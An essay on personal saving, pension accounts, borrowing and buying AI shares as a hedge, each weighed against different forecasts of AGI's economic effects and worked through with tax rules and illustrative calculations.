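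Owners can also lose their power while keeping their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares humanity after AGI to the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats began with most of the capital and control of the government, but they lost their dominance because most of the growth happened in factories and railways that other people founded. Someone who buys an index fund today owns existing companies and could similarly miss the growth of new ones. Shareholders also have little control over managers, and would have less if the managers were AIs that thought faster than the shareholders did.

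Even small losses to newcomers can greatly reduce existing owners' share of a growing economy. If newcomers capture 1% of the owners' remaining share in each round of growth, the owners have 37% of their original share left after 100 rounds. Beren thinks newcomers have historically captured more than half, and at 50% a round the owners would have less than 1% left after seven rounds. But if the economy grew 1,000-fold over those seven rounds, the owners would still be almost eight times as rich as when they started. Beren expects human owners to get richer like this while they lose control of the future. This is a good reason not to rely on savings for political influence, but a much weaker reason to doubt that savings will pay for groceries.

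### Tiny shares of a vast economy

Some people think the future economy will be so large that even a tiny share of it would justify enormous sacrifices now. If a few thousand dollars of shares could one day buy a moon or a galaxy, a holiday looks like a terrible use of the money. *Against the Permanent Underclass* describes its author's acquaintances scrambling to "get the bag" before their earning power disappears. Trammell and Patel explain how someone could join the future's largest owners by accumulating capital early, taking unusually large risks, and saving almost everything after getting rich. They warn that people who start far behind will probably go bust, and they offer the plan only to those who care about how their wealth compares with other people's, not just how much they will have.

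The usual reply is that extra wealth does less and less good. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* mocks the idea of spending the last years before AGI working on business software to own a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's.

With log utility, the size of the future makes no difference by itself. Going from one galaxy to two adds as much utility as going from $50,000 a year to $100,000. In the two-period model, a person with log utility who halves their spending now to double their share of the future loses as much as they gain, even if they are certain to receive the share. If they think there is a 10% chance that savings will determine shares, the expected gain is a tenth of the loss. If everyone also receives a large public share, saving an extra $10,000 won't come close to doubling a person's total share. People with a g of 3 have even less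 to gain, because a second galaxy would add almost nothing to their utility.

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026) argues that resources in the far future will buy years of life, not just luxuries. A thousand galaxies could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long as one galaxy, and it isn't obvious that later years are worth less than earlier ones. If they aren't, a one-in-a-million chance that $10,000 will buy a billion extra years is worth 1,000 years on average, and hardly anything a person could buy today would be worth as much.

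Few people value years that way. Someone who did would give up 50 years of certain life for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 years. The calculation can also justify spending the $10,000 on anything else that might help, such as better health or research that makes catastrophe less likely, since a person has to be alive to collect. It also assumes that property rights will let small owners keep their shares for millions of years, although a commenter on the same post expects richer people to use their wealth to take from poorer people. The post calls for governments to stop the race by giving everybody shares that they cannot sell, in which case saving more would not buy a bigger share.

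### The value of a saved dollar in each scenario

We can compare these possibilities by multiplying how much a saved dollar buys by how much good the purchase does. Let b be what the dollar buys relative to the ordinary future, after investment returns, taxes and losses. Let c be the person's yearly spending, including whatever their savings provide. If they would spend $40,000 a year in the ordinary future and have log utility, then:

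value of a saved dollar = b × $40,000/c

A saved dollar is worth 1 in the ordinary future. The other values in the table below are invented, but they show how someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich can still have good reason to keep paying into a pension, because a less likely outcome can largely determine how much they should save. Suppose someone thinks that, if they survive AGI, there is an 80% chance of shared abundance and a 20% chance that wages disappear and no public income replaces them. If they survive, a saved dollar is then worth 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 4, or about 0.9, nearly all of it from the less likely outcome. On the earlier odds of 40% ordinary, 40% survival and 20% catastrophe, they should save roughly 86% of the normal amount. With g at 3, the dollar is worth about 1.4 and they should save almost the full amount.

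A loan is the lender's property, so if all property claims collapse, borrowers may never have to repay. If only small owners lose their claims, a household could lose its savings and still owe the bank.

| If people survive AGI and … | What a saved dollar buys (b) | Yearly spending (c) | Value of a saved dollar | Saving and borrowing it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wages disappear, owners keep earning and there is no public income | 3 | $30,000 | 4 | Save more; avoid debts that outlast wages |
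| a public income replaces wages and governments tax capital | 1.5 | $80,000 | 0.75 | Save somewhat less; borrow what the public income could repay |
| everyone shares in abundance | 3 | $1,000,000 | 0.12 | Save little; borrow to spend sooner |
| human owners lose power but get richer | 3 | $200,000 | 0.6 | Save less; some borrowing is affordable |
| wages disappear and small owners lose most of their property | 0.3 | $15,000 | 0.8 | Save slightly less; avoid debt |
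| all existing property claims become void | 0 | Any | 0 | Spend now; borrow if debts become void too |
| savings buy lasting shares of a vast economy, and each extra year of life is worth as much as the last | Enormous | Enormous | No clear limit | Save almost everything; borrow only to invest |

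## How much to put into a pension

Few combinations of these outcomes justify putting nothing into a pension. Two prominent people who expect very powerful AI soon think it is justified anyway, for opposite reasons. Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that nobody should worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". He expects AI and robots to make goods so plentiful that everyone can have whatever they want (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years because he expects AI to kill everyone, probably within a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

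### Musk's advice and the replies

RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) quotes Musk as calling retirement saving irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". His predictions included AI surpassing the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and better medical care within five years than anyone can get now. His condition is too weak, because either prediction could come true while retirees still had rent to pay. Saving would be irrelevant only if abundance reached everyone before they needed their savings.

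Musk's advice doesn't work for many older workers even if his timeline is right. He has said that work will become optional within 10 to 20 years. If that happens in 15 years, a 60-year-old who retires at 65 will first have to pay for ten years of retirement, which costs $400,000 at $40,000 a year.

Most of the replies were about who would get the new wealth. Shamubeel Eaqub, an economist at a New Zealand fund manager, told RNZ that creating wealth is different from distributing it, and that no mechanism exists to make everyone equally well off. In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, Varghese describes a worker in the United Arab Emirates whose bills fall by 100 dirhams a month because of AI, but whose pay falls by 400 because of fewer shifts, leaving the worker poorer even though goods are cheaper. Many workers there also plan to retire abroad, and Varghese asks which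 country would pay them Musk's universal income.

In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, a column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted, the economist Allison Schrager (2026) argues that people would need savings even if AI went extremely well. If AI cures cancer, she says, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. They may also want human carers, whose wages would probably rise. If AI turns out more like railroads or electricity, share prices will go up, but probably not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. And if AI disappoints, the market could fall and take years to recover.

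Schrager accepts that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but says people shouldn't base their retirement strategy on that possibility. The saving formula largely supports her at moderate odds. For someone who works for 40 years and is retired for 20, a 20% chance of catastrophe lowers saving only to about 86% of normal under log utility, provided savings stay useful if there is no catastrophe. Soares's much higher odds justify a large cut in saving.

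Eaqub also argues that people who prepare will be fine if things go badly and can be pleased if things go well. This argument is weaker because it leaves out what they give up by saving.

### Saving in proportion to the odds

In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Denkenberger (2025) proposed that savers estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, then save that percentage of what they normally would. Someone who would normally save $20,000 a year and puts that chance at 40% would save $8,000.

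The rule is easy to use, and it closely matches the saving formula if the saver has log utility, retirement is short compared with working life, and savings become worthless once transformative AI exists. The result is too low for people who are more risk-averse than log utility implies, because the rule cuts their retirement spending in proportion to the odds that their savings will still have value.

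The $60,000 worker from earlier, who works for 40 years and is retired for 20, shows how large the error can be. If this worker saves $8,000 a year, they spend $52,000 a year while working and $16,000 in retirement, ignoring interest. With a risk aversion (g) of 3, an extra dollar does about 34 times as much good at $16,000 as at $52,000. Multiplied by the 40% chance of needing the saved dollar, that is still almost 14 times as much good as a dollar spent now, so the worker should save much more.

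The table gives the worker's yearly retirement spending if transformative AI doesn't arrive. Normal saving would provide $40,000.

| Chance of no transformative AI before retirement | Proportional rule | Saving formula, log utility | Saving formula, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $32,000 | $34,300 | $38,000 |
| 40% | $16,000 | $20,000 | $32,300 |
| 20% | $8,000 | $10,900 | $27,100 |

Every figure assumes that savings are useless after transformative AI. Denkenberger accepts that this may be wrong, since governments might pay too little basic income or none at all. Denkenberger's initial calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than the rule implies, but most of the intended readers were young enough to adjust their saving later.

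The 20% row resembles a case discussed on the forum LessWrong. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) asked whether readers had changed their habits as timelines shortened. Both people who replied argued against saving less. One wrote that even someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them.

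A public pension can make the rule's figure too high instead. The average American retiree gets $2,095 a month from Social Security (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement Because He's Afraid*). If the $60,000 worker expects that much, about $25,000 a year, normal saving falls to $11,600. At a 40% chance of no transformative AI, the rule then gives $4,600, while the formula gives zero under log utility and $7,000 with g = 3. So people can save less than the rule implies if they could live on Social Security without much distress, but should save more if they would hate it.

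Denkenberger makes two exceptions to the rule. People who expect AI to take their job soon should save more, although Denkenberger suspects that the ability to switch to other work quickly is worth more than savings. A generous employer match can also justify saving more. In a later comment, Denkenberger called Joel Becker's detailed financial model, which accounts for AGI, "way better" than the rule.

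### Which account to use

Some people with short timelines keep their savings out of pensions so that they can reach the money at any time, and one forum post describes an organization where nobody pays into a pension. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (Kaufman, 2024) argues that avoiding pensions is often a bad decision, at least in the United States.

Americans mostly save for retirement in a 401(k), which an employer provides, or an IRA, which they open themselves. With a traditional account, savers pay no income tax on what they put in, but owe it on everything they take out. With a Roth account, they pay income tax on what they put in, but generally owe nothing on withdrawals after age 59½, including any investment growth.

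Kaufman notes that a Roth 401(k), unlike an ordinary investment account, lets its owner avoid tax on gains, including gains that only keep up with inflation. Kaufman also says that the first $1.5 million or so in retirement accounts is safe in a bankruptcy, and that people who win a lawsuit against the owner can take an IRA but not a 401(k). Means tests for public support usually ignore retirement accounts too, according to Kaufman. These protections are especially useful to someone who fears losing their job to AI, since they might need public support or be unable to pay their debts. Kaufman guesses that future rules for counting people's assets will also tend to leave out retirement accounts.

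Kaufman also argues that owners can reach the money earlier than most people think. The IRS, the US tax authority, charges an additional 10% tax on withdrawals before age 59½ unless an exception applies. The IRS's *Topic no. 557, Additional tax on early distributions* explains that for IRAs this charge is added to ordinary income tax and applies only to the taxable part of the withdrawal. Its *Early Retirement Distributions and Your Taxes* confirms that the 10% charge doesn't apply to withdrawals of contributions that have already been taxed. An early withdrawal from a Roth 401(k) counts as a mixture of contributions and gains, but a Roth IRA pays out contributions first, so Kaufman suggests moving the money from the Roth 401(k) to a Roth IRA before withdrawing it.

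The gains are harder to reach than Kaufman implies. He says owners can withdraw them tax-free after five years through a series of "substantially equal" yearly payments. The IRS lists such payments only as an exception to the 10% charge, so a Roth owner under 59½ would still owe income tax on the gains. The payments must also be spread over the owner's life expectancy, so a 40-year-old who expects AGI in ten years could withdraw less than half the money by then.

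Losing a job doesn't by itself exempt anyone from the 10% charge. People who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can draw on that employer's 401(k) without the charge, but not on an IRA. IRA owners, but not 401(k) owners, can avoid it on money they withdraw for health insurance while unemployed, for higher education, or for a first home (up to $10,000). Owners of either account can make one emergency withdrawal a year of up to $1,000 without the charge.

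Britain is much stricter. Most people can't touch a private pension before age 55, and the limit rises to 57 on 6 April 2028. There are exceptions for ill health and for some people with older rights to retire early. For anyone else, pension schemes generally aren't allowed to pay out early, and taking the money early brings a tax charge of at least 40%, according to the tax guidance group LITRG. A British 35-year-old who puts money into a pension in 2026 can't reach it until 2048. If AGI ends their wages in 2031, they will have to wait 17 years to use it. They can keep other savings in an ISA, an account with tax-free growth that usually allows withdrawals at any time.

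Kaufman's case for flexibility works for Americans but not for British savers, who have to consider how likely they are to want the money before 57. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026) describes how he needed to draw on accessible savings to give away 81% in 2025, because he thought powerful AI was coming so quickly.

### A 35-year-old's next $1,000

An American aged 35 has $1,000 of pay to spend, invest in an ordinary taxable account or put into a traditional 401(k). They pay 22% income tax now and when they withdraw money, and 15% tax on gains in the taxable account. Their investments return 3% a year above inflation. The employer adds 50 cents for each dollar put into the 401(k), which is an assumption rather than a typical figure.

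After tax, the money would buy $780 worth of goods now. The table shows what it would buy later, in today's prices, if the person withdraws it when AGI arrives. If AGI takes 40 years, they retire at 65 as usual and spend the money then.

| Where the $1,000 goes | AGI in 5 years, spent at 40 | AGI in 15 years, spent at 50 | AGI in 40 years, spent at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable account | $886 | $1,150 | $1,726 |
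| 401(k) without a match | $788 | $1,059 | $1,893 |
| 401(k) with a 50% match | $1,182 | $1,589 | $2,840 |

Without a match, the taxable account is better if AGI arrives early, because the 10% charge costs more than the tax the 401(k) saves. At 65 there is no charge, so the 401(k) is worth more. Inflation would increase the difference, since investors owe tax on gains in the taxable account even when those gains only reflect rising prices. At 3% inflation, the taxable account would be worth about $1,657 in today's dollars at 65, instead of $1,726.

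With the match, the 401(k) leaves the person with more money on all three dates. Even if they take the money out after five years and pay the charge, they have about $300 more than they would with the taxable account. A match of just over 12 cents on the dollar would be enough to break even.

The early-withdrawal charge also matters less if the person has lost their job to AGI. If their income tax rate has fallen from 22% to 12%, the 12% tax and the 10% charge add up to the 22% they avoided when they put the money in. The unmatched 401(k) then provides $904 at age 40, the same as the taxable account would if they owed no tax on its gain.

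Whether to save the $1,000 depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. Suppose a dollar will do half as much good on average after AGI as it does today, counting catastrophe as zero, and as much good as today in an ordinary retirement. Someone who puts the chances of AGI in 5, 15 and 40 years at 30%, 30% and 40% would then do more good by saving. The matched contribution would do as much good as spending $1,552 today, the unmatched 401(k) $1,034 and the taxable account $996, while spending the money now would do only $780 worth.

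With chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the matched contribution is still the best choice, at $877. Spending the money now comes second at $780, ahead of the taxable account ($611) and the unmatched 401(k) ($585). On these odds, the 35-year-old should contribute enough to get the full match and spend the rest, apart from an emergency reserve.

This result depends on the person already having enough to live on in old age. If they would be poor at 65, so that a dollar would do them twice as much good then as now, the value of the taxable account rises to $783, which makes it about as good as spending. If money will be worthless to them after AGI, the value of the matched contribution falls to $284 on the shorter timeline, and spending everything is the better choice. Someone as sure of extinction as Soares can therefore have good reason to turn down even a generous match, but someone who only thinks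 AGI is likely by 2031 usually does not.

Very high returns also change which kind of account is best. If the investments grow tenfold in five years and the person withdraws everything at 40, the taxable account provides $6,747 and the unmatched traditional 401(k) $6,800, at the tax rates above. A Roth account provides only $5,554, because the owner pays income tax on the contribution, then income tax and the 10% charge on the gains. Kaufman's preferred comparison is therefore least favorable to people who expect AI shares to soar and want to spend the gains before 59½. They could lose less by withdrawing only what they need, which might be a small part of the account after a tenfold gain.

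### Common mistakes

Giving up an employer match is probably the most expensive mistake, and people can make it by accident when they apply the proportional rule to all their contributions. A worker who normally contributes $6,000 a year and gets a 50% match might cut their contribution to $2,400 because they see a 40% chance of an ordinary retirement. Their employer's contribution would then fall from $3,000 to $1,200 a year. Cutting unmatched saving first avoids this loss. It is also worth checking how long they have to stay in the job before they can keep the employer's contributions, since someone who expects AI to replace them in a year might never get that money.

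The opposite mistake is to put every spare dollar into a pension and keep nothing for a spell of unemployment. In a Federal Reserve survey reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, only 55% of American adults said they had a rainy-day fund covering three months of expenses. A 40-year-old who loses their job and needs $3,500 a month for six months, or $21,000, has to take about $26,900 out of a traditional 401(k) if they owe 12% income tax and the 10% early-withdrawal charge. The charge alone costs them almost $2,700. If layoffs coincide with a fall in share prices, they also have to sell their investments at a low price. Cash in a savings account avoids both problems, and the person can use it while still employed, when many 401(k) plans restrict withdrawals.

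A 56-year-old who leaves a job and moves their 401(k) into an IRA loses the right to withdraw that money without the 10% charge until they are 59½. Other people start a series of equal payments without realizing that if they stop or change them too soon, they can owe the charge on everything they have already taken out.

People who stop saving can also easily let the money disappear into everyday spending. Denkenberger suggests that they give much of it to causes they care about while it can still make a difference. Those who want to travel or spend more time with their children could set the money aside for that instead. People have little to gain by saving less if they can't think of anything they would rather have now.

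## Borrowing to spend before AGI arrives

People who have stopped saving and want more money before AGI arrives can borrow it. Chow and colleagues argued for this in a January 2023 forum post, which they later developed into a paper. Someone who expects to be either very rich or dead in ten years values a dollar now far more than a dollar then. Lenders who don't share that forecast charge ordinary rates, so their loans look cheap to someone who does.

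### The argument for borrowing

The post gives a deliberately extreme example of a person who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as this year. If they borrow $10 at zero interest, they will repay $5 on average, because half the time they will be dead. They gain from borrowing at any interest rate below 100%. At 100%, they would repay $20 half the time, or $10 on average, so they would break even.

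Expecting to be rich also makes borrowing more attractive, because repaying the loan will hurt less. Chow and colleagues conclude that people whose timelines make them discount the future more heavily than the market does should borrow, "or at least save less". A bet that interest rates will rise pays off only if investors change their minds in time, but the argument for borrowing holds even if they never do.

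The post's model can also be used to estimate the highest interest rate worth paying on a loan. It assumes that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. Without transformative AI, the model's real interest rate is 2.8%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years raises the 30-year rate by 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years raises it by 13. The rate rises less for a ten-year loan because transformative AI has less time to arrive. On the same assumptions, borrowing for ten years is worthwhile at up to about 8% above inflation for a household that sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and at up to about 12% for one that sees a 50% chance within five.

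Those limits are too high for anyone who doubts that they will share in the growth. In their later paper, Chow and colleagues note that if a change makes people richer in some futures and poorer in others, it may not lower the value of future money, because an extra dollar matters most when people are poor. They also acknowledge that growth gives no reason to borrow if new goods keep money just as useful, or if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's. The risk of extinction would still be a reason to borrow in both cases.

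In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin called new goods one of the two or three best objections to the argument. He wasn't convinced, partly because people in such a rich future could probably afford life extension without having saved for it. His reply applies only to people who share in that wealth.

### What lenders charge

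The post compared its model with the US government's 30-year real rate, which was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Households borrow at much higher rates. On 3 December 2026, the average rate was 7.21% for a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage and 6.5% for a 15-year one, according to figures from the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac reported in Associated Press' *Mortgage rates remain near 2026 high as 30-year rate stays at 7.21%* (2026). The 30-year rate was 6.19% a year earlier, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). The increase adds about $200 a month to payments on a new $300,000 mortgage.

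Loans without collateral cost even more. The Federal Reserve's *G.19 Consumer Credit* (2026) reports an average rate of 11.86% on two-year personal loans in May 2026. This is an average of each bank's most common rate, so a borrower with poor credit could pay much more. The same release reports a rate of 22.36% on credit card accounts that incur interest.

The table shows how likely catastrophe would have to be for a loan to break even, assuming AGI made nobody richer. It also assumes 3% inflation, an income that keeps up with prices, and a borrower who would otherwise value spending equally in every year.

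| Loan | Interest rate | Rate after inflation | Break-even chance of catastrophe, per year | The same chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year mortgage | 7.21% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 33% |
| Loan in the example below | 8% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 38% |
| Personal loan | 11.86% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 56% |
| Credit card | 22.36% | 18.8% | 15.8% | 82% |

For someone who sees a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, mortgage rates are well below the limit, but the average personal loan rate is slightly above it. Credit card rates are too high even for someone who sees a 50% chance within five years. People can't easily turn a mortgage into spending money, though. Most borrowers use it to buy a home, and those who want cash must already have equity in one.

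Fixed rates suit the argument best, since Chow and colleagues want borrowers to lock in a rate before other investors come to share their view. A borrower with a variable rate who is right about AGI could see their payments rise as a result.

### A loan of $50,000

Suppose someone borrows $50,000 for ten years at 8% and repays it in equal yearly installments of about $7,450. If catastrophe comes after five years, they never repay the $29,750 of principal they still owe. But they have already paid $37,260 in installments, so the loan has let them spend only about $12,740 more overall. If catastrophe doesn't come, they repay about $74,500 in total.

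Loans that defer more of the principal benefit the borrower more if a catastrophe occurs, but cost more if none does. The table compares three ways to borrow $50,000, with one payment at the end of each year.

| Loan | Yearly payment | Paid after five years | Still owed after five years | Total paid if it runs its full term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years at 8%, equal payments | $7,450 | $37,260 | $29,750 | $74,500 |
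| Ten years at 8%, interest only | $4,000, plus $50,000 at the end | $20,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| 30-year mortgage at 7.21% | $4,110 | $20,570 | $47,060 | $123,400 |

We can test the loan with equal payments using the earlier odds of a 40% chance of an ordinary future, 40% of surviving AGI and 20% of catastrophe. We assume the borrower spends $40,000 a year, inflation is 3%, and AGI comes either in exactly five years or not for at least ten. If they survive AGI, they have an 80% chance of spending $1 million a year and a 20% chance of losing their wages and spending $20,000 a year.

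In today's prices, the loan gives them about $15,900 more to spend over the first five years and about $29,400 less over the next five. Weighted by the odds of each future and the good a dollar would do there, the later payments are as bad as losing $16,900 today. The loan therefore leaves them slightly worse off in expectation, but only because of an 8% chance of being poor after AGI. If survival always meant abundance, the later payments would be as bad as losing only $12,200, and the loan would be worth taking.

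At 11.86% interest, the borrower should refuse the loan even if survival always means abundance, because it would add only $9,700 to their spending in the first five years, while the later payments would count for about $14,500.

The interest-only loan comes out slightly ahead at 8%, since it provides about $31,700 of extra spending and the later payments count for $30,400. This result is misleading because the calculation ignores that paying the final $50,000 would make each remaining dollar more valuable to the borrower. Someone who lives on $40,000 a year can't pay $50,000 in one year. They would have to save for it or find another lender, possibly after losing their job to AGI.

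### Borrowing to give

Chow and colleagues mention that people might borrow to fund "wild parties" but suggest philanthropy, including AI safety work, as a natural alternative. The case for borrowing can be stronger for donors than for consumers, because a charity may still find good uses for $50,000 when one person would have run out of enjoyable ways to spend it.

A donor who can afford the loan could instead give the $7,450 to charity every year. The loan gets $50,000 to the charity at once, while yearly giving gets it $37,260 by year five and $74,500 by year ten. Borrowing provides $12,740 more if catastrophe comes after five years and $24,500 less if the donor would have given for all ten years. Borrowing makes sense if a dollar given today does at least one and a half times as much good as the average dollar given over the next ten years. That could be true of research that is useful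 only if it is finished before AGI, though the donor will have to repay the loan if the research prevents a catastrophe.

*Neartermists* are donors who focus on helping people in the near future. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* argues that these donors should take AGI into account when comparing projects and possibly prepare to spend all their money quickly if they get a warning. One of its speculative examples is a cheaper mosquito net that stops working within a year. A fund that already has money can follow this advice without borrowing. Chow and colleagues also say they aren't asking philanthropists for a radical change.

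### Reasons to borrow less

People can gain little by borrowing for their own spending, even with the best plan. Suppose a worker with log utility earns $60,000, has no savings, plans ten years ahead, and sees a 50% chance of catastrophe after five. If they can borrow at 8% interest, with 3% inflation, their best plan is to borrow about $11,600 a year for five years and then live on about $45,300 a year while they repay it. This does them as much good as a 2.5% pay rise. At 11.86% interest, the best plan is worth less than a 1% pay rise, which hardly seems worth the stress of being in debt.

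Many people with short timelines don't want to spend much more anyway. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to Chow and colleagues' post, predicts that investors who expect transformative AI will perhaps take more vacations and raise their consumption "a bit". (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that market prices reflect all public information.) A commenter named Carl reports that investors who expect AGI soon also like cheap 30-year mortgages. But they use the borrowed money to hold more investments rather than to spend it, which has its own risks, such as margin calls.

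*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises readers to take a family trip to Italy now, but not to max out their credit cards. A $7,500 trip charged to a card at 22.36% interest and repaid in three equal yearly payments costs about $11,100. Travelers could instead save up and go next year for $7,500, unless they think there is a good chance that next year will be too late. People with savings should spend some of them before borrowing, since giving up a 3% return costs less than paying 8% interest.

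Repayments are hardest to make if the borrower loses their job to AGI before AGI lowers prices. A person who loses their job three years into the $50,000 loan still owes about $38,800. If they then live on $20,000 a year, the loan payments take 37% of it. Refinancing would be difficult without a salary, particularly if thousands of other people lost their jobs in the same month and lenders became cautious. This risk can also lead people who expect AGI to save more because their future income is less certain, which is called precautionary saving.

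Lenders base their offers on income and credit history, so people with unsteady work may not be able to borrow at average rates. Borrowing against a home lowers the rate, but someone who does this to travel and then falls behind on payments after losing their job could lose the home, which is less likely with an unsecured loan.

In the ordinary future, debt can do much more harm if the borrower has children or other dependants. They have to live on a smaller household budget, and if the borrower dies, the estate usually pays the lender before the heirs. Anyone who co-signed the loan would owe any debt the estate doesn't cover.

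### Whether AGI would raise or erase old debts

AGI could make a fixed debt much harder to repay. Commenters on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* expect consumer goods to become far cheaper. If prices and the borrower's income both fell by half, a $7,450 payment would mean giving up as many goods and services as $14,900 buys today. This assumes that dollar prices fall across the economy, which central banks usually try to prevent and might be able to by creating more money.

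If governments created so much money that prices doubled, the same payment would be worth $3,725 in today's money. The borrower benefits only if they have a fixed rate and their income also rises. Rapid economic growth could make the debt trivial without inflation, but only for borrowers who share in the growth.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* gives a reason to fear even debts that are easy to repay. Suppose one of the 100 households in the earlier example takes on $50,000 of debt to live better for a few years. If shares of AI labor are proportional to wealth, its income after AI arrives will permanently be about $25,000 a year instead of $50,000. If wealth has no effect on shares, the household loses nothing beyond the debt.

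Debts could also disappear if a government cancelled them after mass unemployment or if all financial claims collapsed. Anyone who borrows in the hope of this is assuming that a cancellation would cover their kind of loan and come before the lender takes their house, and that a collapse would leave them with what they need to live on.

### Borrowing without expecting to repay

Taking out a loan is not dishonest just because the borrower thinks a catastrophe will probably cut it short. Any borrower might die before repaying, and lenders allow for some losses when they set their rates. If humanity goes extinct, no lender will be alive to need the money. Before then, the lender does give up some spending, which in the $50,000 example comes to $12,740 over their last five years. But they chose to make the loan, and they can read the same forecasts about AI as the borrower.

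The borrower owes the lender a sincere intention to repay if the world carries on as usual. Someone who plans to default in that case is making a promise they don't mean. It is also deceptive to put a salary on a loan application while secretly planning to resign the following month, because resigning makes default more likely whatever happens with AI. American bankruptcy courts can refuse to cancel debts obtained by fraud.

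If the forecast is wrong, people other than the borrower may also lose money. A well-paid engineer who borrows $50,000 and keeps working will personally pay about $24,500 in interest. A person on a low income might default, and then the lender loses money and may charge other customers more. A parent who co-signed a loan because their child was sure AGI would arrive by 2030 could spend their retirement repaying it, even if they never believed the forecast. End-of-the-world bets between individuals work like loans and raise the same problem.

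## Owning AI assets as insurance against losing one's job

Someone who fears that AGI will end their wages could buy assets that might gain value if it does, such as shares in AI labs, chip makers, and data-center or power companies. Some of the money that employers stop paying in wages may go to those companies instead.

### How much cover costs

A worker who earns $80,000 a year and plans to work for 20 more years has future wages worth about $1.19 million today, discounted at 3%. If AGI ends those wages after year five, the worker collects about $366,000 of that value and loses about $824,000.

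Suppose that in this future AI shares end up worth three times as much as the same money in safe savings. Each dollar the worker has moved from savings into AI shares then gains them $2, so they need $412,000 of AI shares to replace the lost wages. If AI shares end up worth m times as much as safe savings, the rule is:

AI shares needed = value of lost wages ÷ (m − 1)

A worker who is also willing to spend the original stake needs only about $275,000, but will have none of it left for retirement.

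| Value of AI shares relative to safe savings (m) | AI shares needed for full cover | Part of the loss that $50,000 of AI shares would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $1,648,000 | 3% |
| 2 times | $824,000 | 6% |
| 3 times | $412,000 | 12% |
| 5 times | $206,000 | 24% |
| 10 times | $92,000 | 55% |

People with few savings can't insure themselves this way. A worker with $50,000 would need AI shares to end up worth more than 17 times as much as safe savings, and would have to invest their emergency fund too. Young people are worst placed, since they have the most wages to lose and have had the least time to save. Some borrow to invest more, which adds further risks.

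Partial cover can still be useful, and some people need less than the full amount. If the worker could earn $30,000 a year in another job after AGI, the loss would be about $515,000, and the gain on $257,000 of AI shares would cover it if the shares tripled.

### Hedging and speculation

Hedgers buy AI shares because they expect to need the money most if they lose their wages, whereas speculators buy them because they think the shares are underpriced.

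Suppose the value of AI shares relative to safe savings either triples, with a 20% chance, because AGI arrives and ends the worker's wages, or otherwise falls by 55%. This ignores catastrophe, in which neither investment is worth anything. On average, a dollar in AI shares becomes 96 cents relative to safe savings, so the worker pays about 4 cents per dollar for insurance.

Owning AI assets as insurance against losing one's job can be a good deal. Suppose a worker has $200,000 in savings, and their savings and future wages are together worth $1.39 million if they keep their job and $566,000 if they lose it. Under log utility, an extra dollar does about 2.5 times as much good if they lose the job as if they keep it.

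A speculator who puts the chance of the same outcome at 40% expects an average result of $1.47, and should want some of the shares even if they are retired on a secure pension. One contributor to the LessWrong post *How to take advantage of the market's irrationality* reasons like this, arguing that if AGI goes well, businesses that neither control AI nor help produce it will be virtually worthless, so the market obviously overvalues them.

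The hedge also depends on AI shares rising in the futures where wages vanish. If they always do, the worker in the example should want $279,000 of AI shares, which is more than their savings. If the shares triple in only three-quarters of those futures and lose 55% in the rest, the best amount drops to about $107,000. If they triple in 57% or fewer of those futures, the worker should buy none, partly because the shares are then a much worse investment on average.

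### Chen's model of AI share prices

If many people want this insurance, they could push up its price. Chen models this using the sudden AI advance described earlier, which cuts the typical household's spending by a quarter.

Households in the model can buy shares in AI companies or in other companies. AI companies initially pay 15% of all dividends. When the advance comes, total dividends rise by half and the AI companies' portion rises to 32%. Their dividends are then 3.2 times their earlier level, while other companies' dividends are 1.2 times theirs. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar also does a household that has become poorer about three times as much good as before. Households will therefore pay more for AI shares than they would for the dividends alone.

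| Yearly chance of the advance | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares per $1 of dividends | Price of other shares per $1 of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | 0% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | 0% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1% | 20% | $20.50 | $12.00 |

In the third row, $10,000 buys AI shares that pay about $377 a year or other shares that pay about $752. Until the advance comes, the AI shareholder gives up that difference every year in return for the insurance. The shareholder can also lose money without any bad news about profits. If investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of the advance from 1% to 0.1%, the price of AI shares would fall by 61%.

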